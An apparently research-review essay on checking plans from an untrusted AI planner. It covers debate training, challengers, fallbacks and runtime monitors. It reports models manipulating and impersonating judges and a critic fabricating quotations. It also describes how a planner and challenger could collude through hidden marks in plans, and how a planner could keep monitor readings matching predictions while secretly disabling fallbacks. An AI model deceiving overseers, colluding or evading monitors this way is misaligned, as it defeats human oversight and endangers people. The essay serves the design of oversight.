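Training the systems against each other changes how they behave. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems by trying to convince a weaker judge. Without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to manipulate the judge. Late in training, nearly all of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers achieved 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the 72.6% peak.

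The critic also learned bad habits. When it could write as much as it liked, it won nearly every time because the judge favoured long criticism, so the researchers had to impose a word limit. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Telling it to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected. A challenger would probably behave the same way if the approver decided by reading its arguments. The main advantage of settling the dispute by measurement is that the challenger's arguments can't change the result of a brake test. But false objections could still waste tests, so the challenger has to be penalised when an objection fails.

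### Cooperation between planner and challenger

The planner and the challenger might work together, especially if they are copies of the same model. The approver can discourage this by making their rewards add up to a constant, as Kenton and colleagues did, so that whatever one gains the other loses. If the two systems care only about these rewards, no agreement between them can leave both better off. If they share some other goal, such as getting a dangerous plan approved, the challenger may accept a lower reward and stay silent.

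Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing both players to mislead the weakened judge. The reward in training led the solver to ignore the instruction and become about as accurate as it was without being told to mislead. The critic, whose role is closer to a challenger's, kept making up errors despite the reward, and this made the judge's decisions worse. The researchers note that an instruction is a weaker test than a harmful goal a model has acquired in training.

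Preventing the planner and the second AI from communicating helps only partly. Hammond and Adam-Day's two provers shared a goal and could agree on a strategy beforehand, but they couldn't communicate while the verifier questioned them. Under those conditions, a verifier can sometimes catch a false account by cross-examining them. However, two copies of the same model may settle on a strategy without ever communicating, because each can work out what the other would do.

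The approver can also test the challenger by giving it plans with known faults. If a challenger withholds half of the faults it finds, the chance that it reports all five planted faults is about 3%. But the planner could mark the plans it wants approved, for example with an unusual route name or an odd number of decimal places, and the challenger could withhold faults only when it sees the mark. The approver's test plans would lack the mark, so the challenger would report every fault in them. Rewriting each plan in a standard format with rounded numbers would remove many such signals, but not one hidden in the choice of route.

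If only the first challenger to report a fault gets the reward, using several challengers makes it harder for them to keep an agreement to stay silent, because each gains by breaking it. This works less well if they all share a goal other than earning the reward.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has the AI systems work together to check disputed claims, and reports that this improves the judge's accuracy by an average of 12.9%. Such cooperation may help when both systems aim for the right answer, but the approver can't assume that the planner does.

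### Flaws that are too hard to locate

Even a determined challenger may know that a certificate is wrong without being able to say where. Debate researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater divides a claim into many difficult parts, one of which is false, and neither side can identify the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that this happened in earlier experiments without anyone intending it.

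The paper's remedy is to make the prover, rather than its opponent, find an error. The prover divides its claim into parts, and its opponent, the *estimator*, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover must then point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with a comparable amount of computing.

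This method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a braking table has 500 rows and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole table is right is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. At 99.99% per row, it would be about 95%. A difference of about one percentage point per row therefore determines whether the table is probably right, and an honest planner may be unable to show which figure is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee a win for an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion.

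A fallback certificate is about as unstable as an argument can be, because one false row makes it false. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, measure this instability with a number ρ. If a claim rests on a majority vote and two thirds of the supporting statements are said to be true, ρ is 4. The claim is false only if at least a quarter of the statements said to be true are false, so a challenger that picks one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one. If all 500 rows have to be true, ρ is 500 and the chance may be only one in 500. When each statement rests on further statements, through *d* levels, the chance of catching a lie in one attempt is at least 1/ρ^*d*.

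Li and colleagues also prove that no other method does much better if the checker can learn about the individual statements only by testing them. Even with an honest challenger's help, a checker needs at least 450 tests to be wrong about the 500-row table at most 5% of the time. In their own protocol, the challenger can defeat an argument just by showing that ρ is above an agreed limit. An approver with a low limit would therefore have to reject every long braking table.

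A challenger on a real road can use a weather report, a photograph of the surface or a record of blocked drains to go straight to the wet patch instead of testing blindly. Knowledge of the road can therefore matter more than computing power. A planner that planted the gap still has the advantage, because it already knows where the gap is. Li and colleagues note that finding a flaw can take far more computation than creating it, and a backdoor in a large network is an extreme example.

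The amount the approver must read is a much smaller obstacle. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, a judge has to inspect at most log(*s*) + 3 bits of a suitable debate. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits. The result does not establish whether real debaters can find the right points to argue about.

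### When the challenger finds nothing

A successful challenge is good evidence of a flaw no matter who made it, because the approver has measured the failure. If the challenger finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the plan is safe. Suppose 10% of submitted plans have a fatal flaw, and the challenger never reports a flaw that isn't there. If it finds 80% of the flaws, a plan that it passes still has about a 2.2% chance of being fatally flawed. If it finds only 10% of them, the chance is 9.1%, barely lower than the original 10%.

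The approver can estimate the challenger's detection rate by planting faults. If the challenger finds all of 59 randomly chosen faults, the approver can be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of faults of the same kind. But the approver can plant only the kinds of fault people have thought of, and the challenger may overlook the same other kinds as the planner. More time doesn't necessarily help, since the challenger may spend it searching the same places more thoroughly.

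## Needing less of the supplied model, before and during execution

An error in the supplied model can't make a certificate false if the certificate doesn't use the faulty part. Before approving a segment, the approver can therefore require a fallback, a plan and a model that leave less room for such errors. Once the vehicle is moving, a monitor can compare what happens with the model's predictions and start the fallback if they differ.

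### Fallbacks that need few facts

Braking to a halt works if the brakes slow the vehicle at some minimum rate *a*, they engage within some time τ, and the road is clear for a distance *D*. The approver can measure all three. Forecasts of traffic and travel time can be wrong without affecting the result. At speed *v*, the vehicle covers *v*τ before the brakes engage and *v*²/(2*a*) afterwards, so it needs

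*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*) < *D*

which gives

*v* < −*a*τ + √(*a*²τ² + 2*aD*)

Suppose the approver assumes a worst-case braking rate of 4 m/s² and the next 30 m is clear. If the brakes engage at once, the speed must stay below √240, or about 15.5 m/s. With half a second of delay, the limit is −2 + √244, or about 13.6 m/s. The calculation no longer uses the supplied figure of 8 m/s². On the wet patch, where the true rate is 5 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 13.6 m/s stops in about 25 m, including the delay.

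At this cautious limit of 13.6 m/s, a 500 m segment takes 37 seconds, compared with 25 seconds at 20 m/s. The planner can keep the higher speed only by leaving 60 m clear. The limit also depends on the assumed worst case being right. If hot brakes can decelerate the vehicle at only 3 m/s², the limit falls to 12 m/s, so the approver has to adopt the lower figure or make sure the brakes are cool.

*Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, gives a computer-checkable version of this rule for a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for a full reaction time. If the freight vehicle might accelerate at 1 m/s² during its half-second delay, its speed limit would be about 13.1 m/s. The rule accounts for every disturbance within fixed bounds, however unlikely, because a disturbance with a 5% probability may well occur on a long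 drive.

Other fallbacks need different facts, and some need many more.

| Fallback | What has to be true | How the approver can check |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry brakes to a halt | Braking rate, brake delay, clear distance | Brake tests, distance sensor |
| A drone hovers | Enough charge, wind below a limit | Battery test, wind sensor |
| A drone lands on a roof | The same, and the roof is flat, empty and not on fire | Inspection of that roof |
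| Staff restore a database | Complete backup, its key, disk space, a program that can read it | Trial restoration |

Hovering needs few facts, but it only gives the drone time to reach a safe state before the battery runs down. Landing can end the flight safely, but only if the place is judged suitable. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to pick landing places from camera images during normal flight, because such models can take several seconds to answer and an emergency may not allow that. The model sometimes picked places near people or cars, so a second component compared descriptions of the surroundings with a list of dangers. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version of this component averaged 90% accuracy across safe and unsafe descriptions. An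 approver would find that hard to accept for a fallback that has to work.

Engineers can sometimes remove a fact from the list. The brakes with the frozen gauge need air pressure to work. If a spring applied the brakes instead and air pressure only held them off, a leak would stop the vehicle, and the approver would no longer have to trust the gauge.

### Restricting the plan and the model

A measured minimum of 4 m/s² is valid only for conditions like those in which it was measured. The approver can require that every state on the segment, and every state the fallback might pass through, lies within the ranges it has tested. These might be speeds up to 18 m/s, loads up to 20 tonnes, wet and dry roads, and brakes below 200 °C.

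The rule covers only variables that the approver records, so brake temperature has to be among them. A crude bound on the temperature may be enough, in which case the approver needn't take a forecast from the supplied model. A 20-tonne vehicle that descends 100 m at a steady speed loses about 20 MJ of potential energy. If all of it went into 400 kg of iron brakes, they would warm by about 107 °C on average. This bound needs no model of airflow or driving style, but it assumes that the engine isn't pushing against the brakes, so the approver would have to forbid that.

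Shorter segments also help, because the theorem on exploitable models guarantees agreement only over short horizons and because a fresh measurement at each checkpoint has less time to go out of date. At 13.6 m/s, the vehicle finishes a 100 m segment in about 7 seconds. The next certificate has to be ready before the current one expires, and *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proves a condition for this. When the computation starts, the current certificate must remain valid for longer than the computing time plus one interval between checks. If a new certificate takes 2 seconds and the system checks every half second, the work has to start more than 2.5 seconds, or 34 m, before the current certificate expires.

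The approver can also refuse models that nobody can read. Fulton and Platzer argue that unless the model of the surroundings is explicit, it is impossible to detect that it has gone wrong or to work out a correction. They prefer differential equations and ordinary programs, which control engineers already know. A reader can see that the braking equation leaves out wetness and temperature, but could not see the same omission in the weights of a large network.

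A long program can be as opaque as a neural network, since an exception for a single road is easy to miss in 100,000 lines of code. But only the model of the fallback has to be readable, so the planner can still use its large neural network to choose routes.

### Trying the fallback out first

The most direct way to avoid relying on a model of the fallback is to run the fallback before anything depends on it. Suppose an AI planner proposes moving a shop's orders to a new database over a weekend. If something goes wrong, staff will restore a backup of the old database and reconnect the old program, which the supplied model predicts will take two hours. To check that prediction without running the fallback, the approver would have to trust claims about backup software, disk speeds and file formats.

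A drill replaces most of those claims with direct observation. People who don't depend on the planner restore the backup on a separate machine, start the old program and compare the restored orders with those in the live database. They also place a test order and record how long everything takes. If the restoration takes five hours and the shop can close for only four, the fallback has failed, even if the model predicted it would work.

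A successful drill proves that this backup worked with this program, key and machine on that day. It leaves several things about later states unproved:

- Customers place new orders in the new database after the switch. At 1,000 orders an hour, restoring the backup six hours later would lose 6,000 of them unless something had recorded them separately.
- Other programs may have changed to suit the new format, so the old database could come back to a system that can no longer use it.
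- The shop can't take back payments and emails that have already gone out.

The planner can also change the conditions that made the drill succeed. It could replace the encryption key, fill the disk, edit the restoration script or shorten the period for which the company keeps backups. An honest migration may involve all of these changes, so they need not look like sabotage. A drill on a separate machine can also miss anything the fallback shares with the system it is meant to rescue. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory as things to check for sharing.

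The approver can address some of these problems by repeating the drill on a copy of each stage the migration reaches, including one with six hours of invented orders. It can keep the backup, the key and the script under an account that the planner can't use. It can also put a checkpoint immediately before the first step that has not been undone in any drill, such as deleting the old database.

Simulated robots allow the same kind of repetition. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the complete state of robot and controller at regular points during 1,562 simulated runs, then restarted from those points 128,340 times. They first confirmed that a restored run without added noise repeated the original. They called a state recoverable if its chance of success, cautiously estimated, was at least 50%. That threshold is far too low for an approver but high enough for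 comparing responses.

One robot controller failed 66 runs on one set of tasks. In 14 of those runs, at least one saved state counted as recoverable if the controller simply carried on. With a fixed recovery script, in which the arm froze, let go of any object and drew back, the number was 33. In some other conditions, the script made recovery less likely. A drill therefore tests one fallback from one state, and its success doesn't show that another fallback would work or that the same one would work eight steps later.

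Nobody can copy a lorry in this way. A full stop at the start of a segment shows that the brakes worked there, at that speed and temperature.

### Checking the model while the plan runs

Some errors appear only during execution. The standard arrangement for handling them in control engineering is called Simplex. An unverified high-performance controller runs the machine, and a monitor determines when to switch to a simple, safe controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and the switching rule has to be designed anew for each use.

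Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, worked out what the monitor must check so that a proof about a model also covers the real machine. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow into or out of the tank, up to 1 litre per second, and acts at least every ε seconds. If the tank holds *x* litres and its capacity is *m*, the proof requires an inflow of at most (*m* − *x*)/ε. A monitor that watches for an overflow is useless because it reacts after the harm. ModelPlex derives three other monitors from the proof:

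- The **controller monitor** checks each command before it reaches the valves. With a 10-litre tank holding 9 litres and ε = 2 seconds, it allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. It would replace a command for 0.8 with a safe one.
- The **model monitor** compares each new reading with the previous one. After 2 seconds at 0.5 litres per second, the tank should hold 10 litres. A reading of 10.2 shows that the model is wrong, but by then the tank has overflowed.
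- The **prediction monitor** leaves room for an error of limited size. If the real inflow can exceed the commanded one by 0.1 litres per second, it allows only 0.4.

A theorem prover does the difficult reasoning before execution, so each monitor only has to evaluate a few comparisons. If every pair of successive readings satisfies the model monitor, the system has stayed safe so far. Safety over the next interval requires a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer write that guarantees are impossible without such a limit, and that the monitor can then only start the fallback as early as possible, with no assurance that it will work.

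In a later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove when a fallback can repair a violation. The monitor can replace a bad command before it takes effect, so the command never endangers the system. But an error in the model can be detected only through physical effects. Their theorem covers model errors if the fallback acts from the state in which the violation began, but a real vehicle has left that state by the time the reading arrives.

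Monitoring therefore weakens the assumption the approver has to make about the model but does not remove it. The approver must still assume that the model's error stays within a known bound during the half second or so that the system needs to react, but not that the model is right for a whole 37-second segment.

Fulton and Platzer use these monitors to restrict a system that learns by trial and error. While the readings fit the model, the learner may take only actions that the controller monitor permits, and it provably never enters an unsafe state if the model is accurate. Once the readings stop fitting, the algorithm lets the learner take any action, because the proof no longer applies. A refined version rewards the learner for bringing reality back into line with the model, which quickly returned it to familiar states in experiments. With an untrusted planner, the approver needs the opposite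 rule, because a planner that gained freedom from a mismatch would have a reason to cause one.

The second algorithm suits an approver better. It starts with several proved models, discards any that the readings contradict, and allows only actions that are safe under every remaining model. The guarantee holds if one of the starting models is accurate. A variant chooses actions that will rule out at least one remaining model, just as a short brake test would rule out a deceleration of either 8 or 5 m/s².

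A monitor that reacts to every small deviation would stop the vehicle constantly. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) used two checks on a simulated racing car steered by a neural network. One was a proved condition for reaching the next point on the route, and the other predicted whether the car was about to hit something. The car could briefly fail the first check, and the fallback took over only when the second predicted a collision. Both checks depended on an accurate model of the car's motion, so an unknown wet patch could make both unreliable.

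It would be better to recognise a false prediction before the real outcome arrives. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network on real transitions to score how plausible a predicted state is. It reached at most 0.80 on two navigation tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They point out that a false prediction can look ordinary until the real outcome arrives, and by then a planner may already have acted on it.

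### An adaptive filter for wrong predictions

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a filter that adjusts its caution after each observation according to the size of the prediction error. Like UNISafe, the ensemble-based filter, it learns *V*, the worst margin still to come, from a world model of camera images. If *V* for the next predicted state falls to a threshold, a safety policy takes over from the main controller.

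At each step *t*, the world model predicts an internal state *ẑ*ₜ. The camera image then arrives, and an encoder infers the state *z*ₜ from the image and the prediction. The error measure is the distance between them:

*e*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *ẑ*ₜ‖

The filter keeps a record of these errors and uses it to set a radius *q*. At any time, *q* is the level that a share 1 − αₜ of the recorded errors stay below. After each step, the filter updates αₜ:

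αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the target α was 0.2 and the step size λ was 0.05. A miss therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01, which narrows it. The two effects balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

The filter then takes the lowest value of *V* among all internal states within this radius of the next prediction. It uses this *pessimistic value* instead of the ordinary one to decide whether to intervene. A cap on the radius, set from earlier recorded runs, keeps the search from including states that make no physical sense. At the start, when the filter has few errors to work from, it sets the radius to the cap.

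The first test used a simulated car in an area with a slippery zone, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. None of the 1,500 training runs included such a zone. The disagreement score from UNISafe's ensemble was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A third method, ACoFi, adapts its threshold by checking whether the learned value is consistent with its own later estimates. It also failed, because a value learned from a wrong model can be consistent with that model. Cao and Bansal's error measure rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away.

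In the next experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of them failures. When the model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and a comparable success rate. A filter without adaptation intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save.

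The researchers then made the model's errors worse by changing the length of its time step or feeding it old images. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the non-adaptive filter or ACoFi. UNISafe failed even less often, but it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and left many attempts unfinished. The new filter also left more attempts unfinished than before, partly because the main controller had never learned to resume after an interruption.

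In the hardware tests, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 action sequences that had failed and 20 that had succeeded, with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs. In normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failing sequences. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many. When the model received images ten steps old, the best of the other filters rescued half as many sequences as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

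Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits only how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, the limit is 30% of steps in a long run, with 95% probability. Over 100 steps, it is 47%. The steps where the error exceeds the radius could all come when the arm is next to the vase. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene.

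The filter has a further weakness for an approver, because it is pessimistic about the next state but still takes *V*, which describes everything after that, from the wrong model. In an eighth of a second of braking on the wet patch, the supplied model gets the speed wrong by about 0.4 m/s. Adding that error to the vehicle's 20 m/s raises the stopping distance under the supplied model from 25 m to only 26 m, while the true distance is 40 m. Like UNISafe's ensemble, the error measure also misses any variable that the supplied model leaves out.

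### When a warning comes in time

The slippery car survived because its mismatch showed early, during ordinary driving. Let *t*₁ be the moment when the readings first differ detectably from the prediction. Let *t*₂ be the last moment at which a fallback already in force would still reach a safe state. After *t*₁, the monitor may have to wait up to *s* seconds for its next reading, take *c* seconds to decide, and need *f* seconds to put the fallback into effect. Monitoring saves the vehicle only if

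*t*₁ + *s* + *c* + *f* ≤ *t*₂

Suppose the vehicle approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s on a wet road where it can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 m to stop, so *t*₂ is when the queue is 40 m away. If *s* and *c* are 0.1 seconds each and *f* is 0.3 seconds, the vehicle covers another 10 m before it brakes, so the mismatch must be detectable at least 50 m from the queue. A sensor that detects a wet surface as soon as the wheels touch it is early enough if the wet patch begins 60 m from the queue, but not if it begins 45 m away.

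Without such a sensor, the mismatch may not show during steady driving. It appears when the vehicle brakes. If the plan first brakes 30 m from the queue, the fallback was lost half a second earlier.

The approver can make *t*₁ earlier by requiring a short burst of full braking while there is still room to stop. In 0.2 seconds, the vehicle should lose 1.6 m/s under the supplied model but loses only 1 m/s on the wet road, a difference that a decent speed sensor can detect. If the burst begins on the wet patch 60 m from the queue, the vehicle can still react and stop with about 10 m to spare.

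The approver doesn't know the real *t*₂, so it has to calculate it from the worst model in its set. Slow sampling uses up the available time. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) gives an example in which a monitor that samples too seldom may miss a rise in risk and activate the trusted controller too late. A wide tolerance also uses up time. Under full braking on the wet patch, the gap between the real and predicted speeds grows by 3 m/s every second, so a tolerance of 0.3 m/s delays the alarm by 0.1 seconds and one of 1.5 m/s delays it by 0.5 seconds.

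The window for recovery can be very short. In one failed run that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined, the robot was still recoverable at step 48 but not at step 56, the next saved point. They also calculated that, when each false alarm makes the robot start again, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it stopped more than 2–3.3% of successful runs. But all the failures they studied were timeouts, so missing one did little harm. An approver trying to prevent a crash can accept many more false alarms.

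### A plan that matches every prediction

To defeat the monitor, a planner has to keep the readings consistent with the model until *t*₂ has passed. It can do this by supplying an accurate model of everything the monitor observes. In the database migration, the planner could correctly predict the number of orders copied, the response times and the free disk space, while one step of the plan replaces the key to the backup. Every reading would match, but the restoration would fail when somebody needed it. The frozen brake gauge would defeat the monitor in the same way.

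An adaptive filter can even make such a trap easier to set. The radius in Cao and Bansal's filter shrinks when recent errors are small, so a model that is almost perfect until just before the trap would leave the filter least cautious when the trap takes effect.

Better analysis of the same readings can't solve this. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves a limit for Simplex systems in mobile phone networks, where phones supply many of the measurements. If a safe run and an unsafe run produce identical measurements, every monitor must treat them alike, so it will either interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one, however much computing power it has. The attacker doesn't have to falsify anything, because a phone can deliberately create bad conditions and report them truthfully. A planner could likewise overheat the brakes and report every other reading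 honestly.

The theorem also determines how many sensors are enough. When an attacker can falsify any *q* sensors and there is no noise, a monitor can keep the system safe without needless interruptions only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be worked out after removing any 2*q* sensors. With two pressure gauges, one of them false, readings of 10 and 0 bar could mean that the pressure is either 10 or 0. A third gauge would show which reading is false. If the approver knows that the planner can't tamper with a particular gauge, that gauge alone is enough. An approver with only two untrusted gauges can fall back whenever they disagree, but the planner can then stop the vehicle whenever it likes.

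Surprise tests make deception riskier for the planner. Suppose the approver's system tests the brakes at random moments, once every 10 seconds on average, and the planner must disable them 5 seconds before the crash. The chance that a test falls within those 5 seconds is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. But by then the fallback is gone, so detecting the failure helps only if the vehicle has another way to stop, such as a spring brake.

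The approver has more control over the commands that could disable the fallback. A monitor can block such a command before it takes effect, without waiting for a reading that may come too late or never differ from the prediction. On the freight vehicle, the brake controller should reject any restart command from the planner while the wheels are turning.
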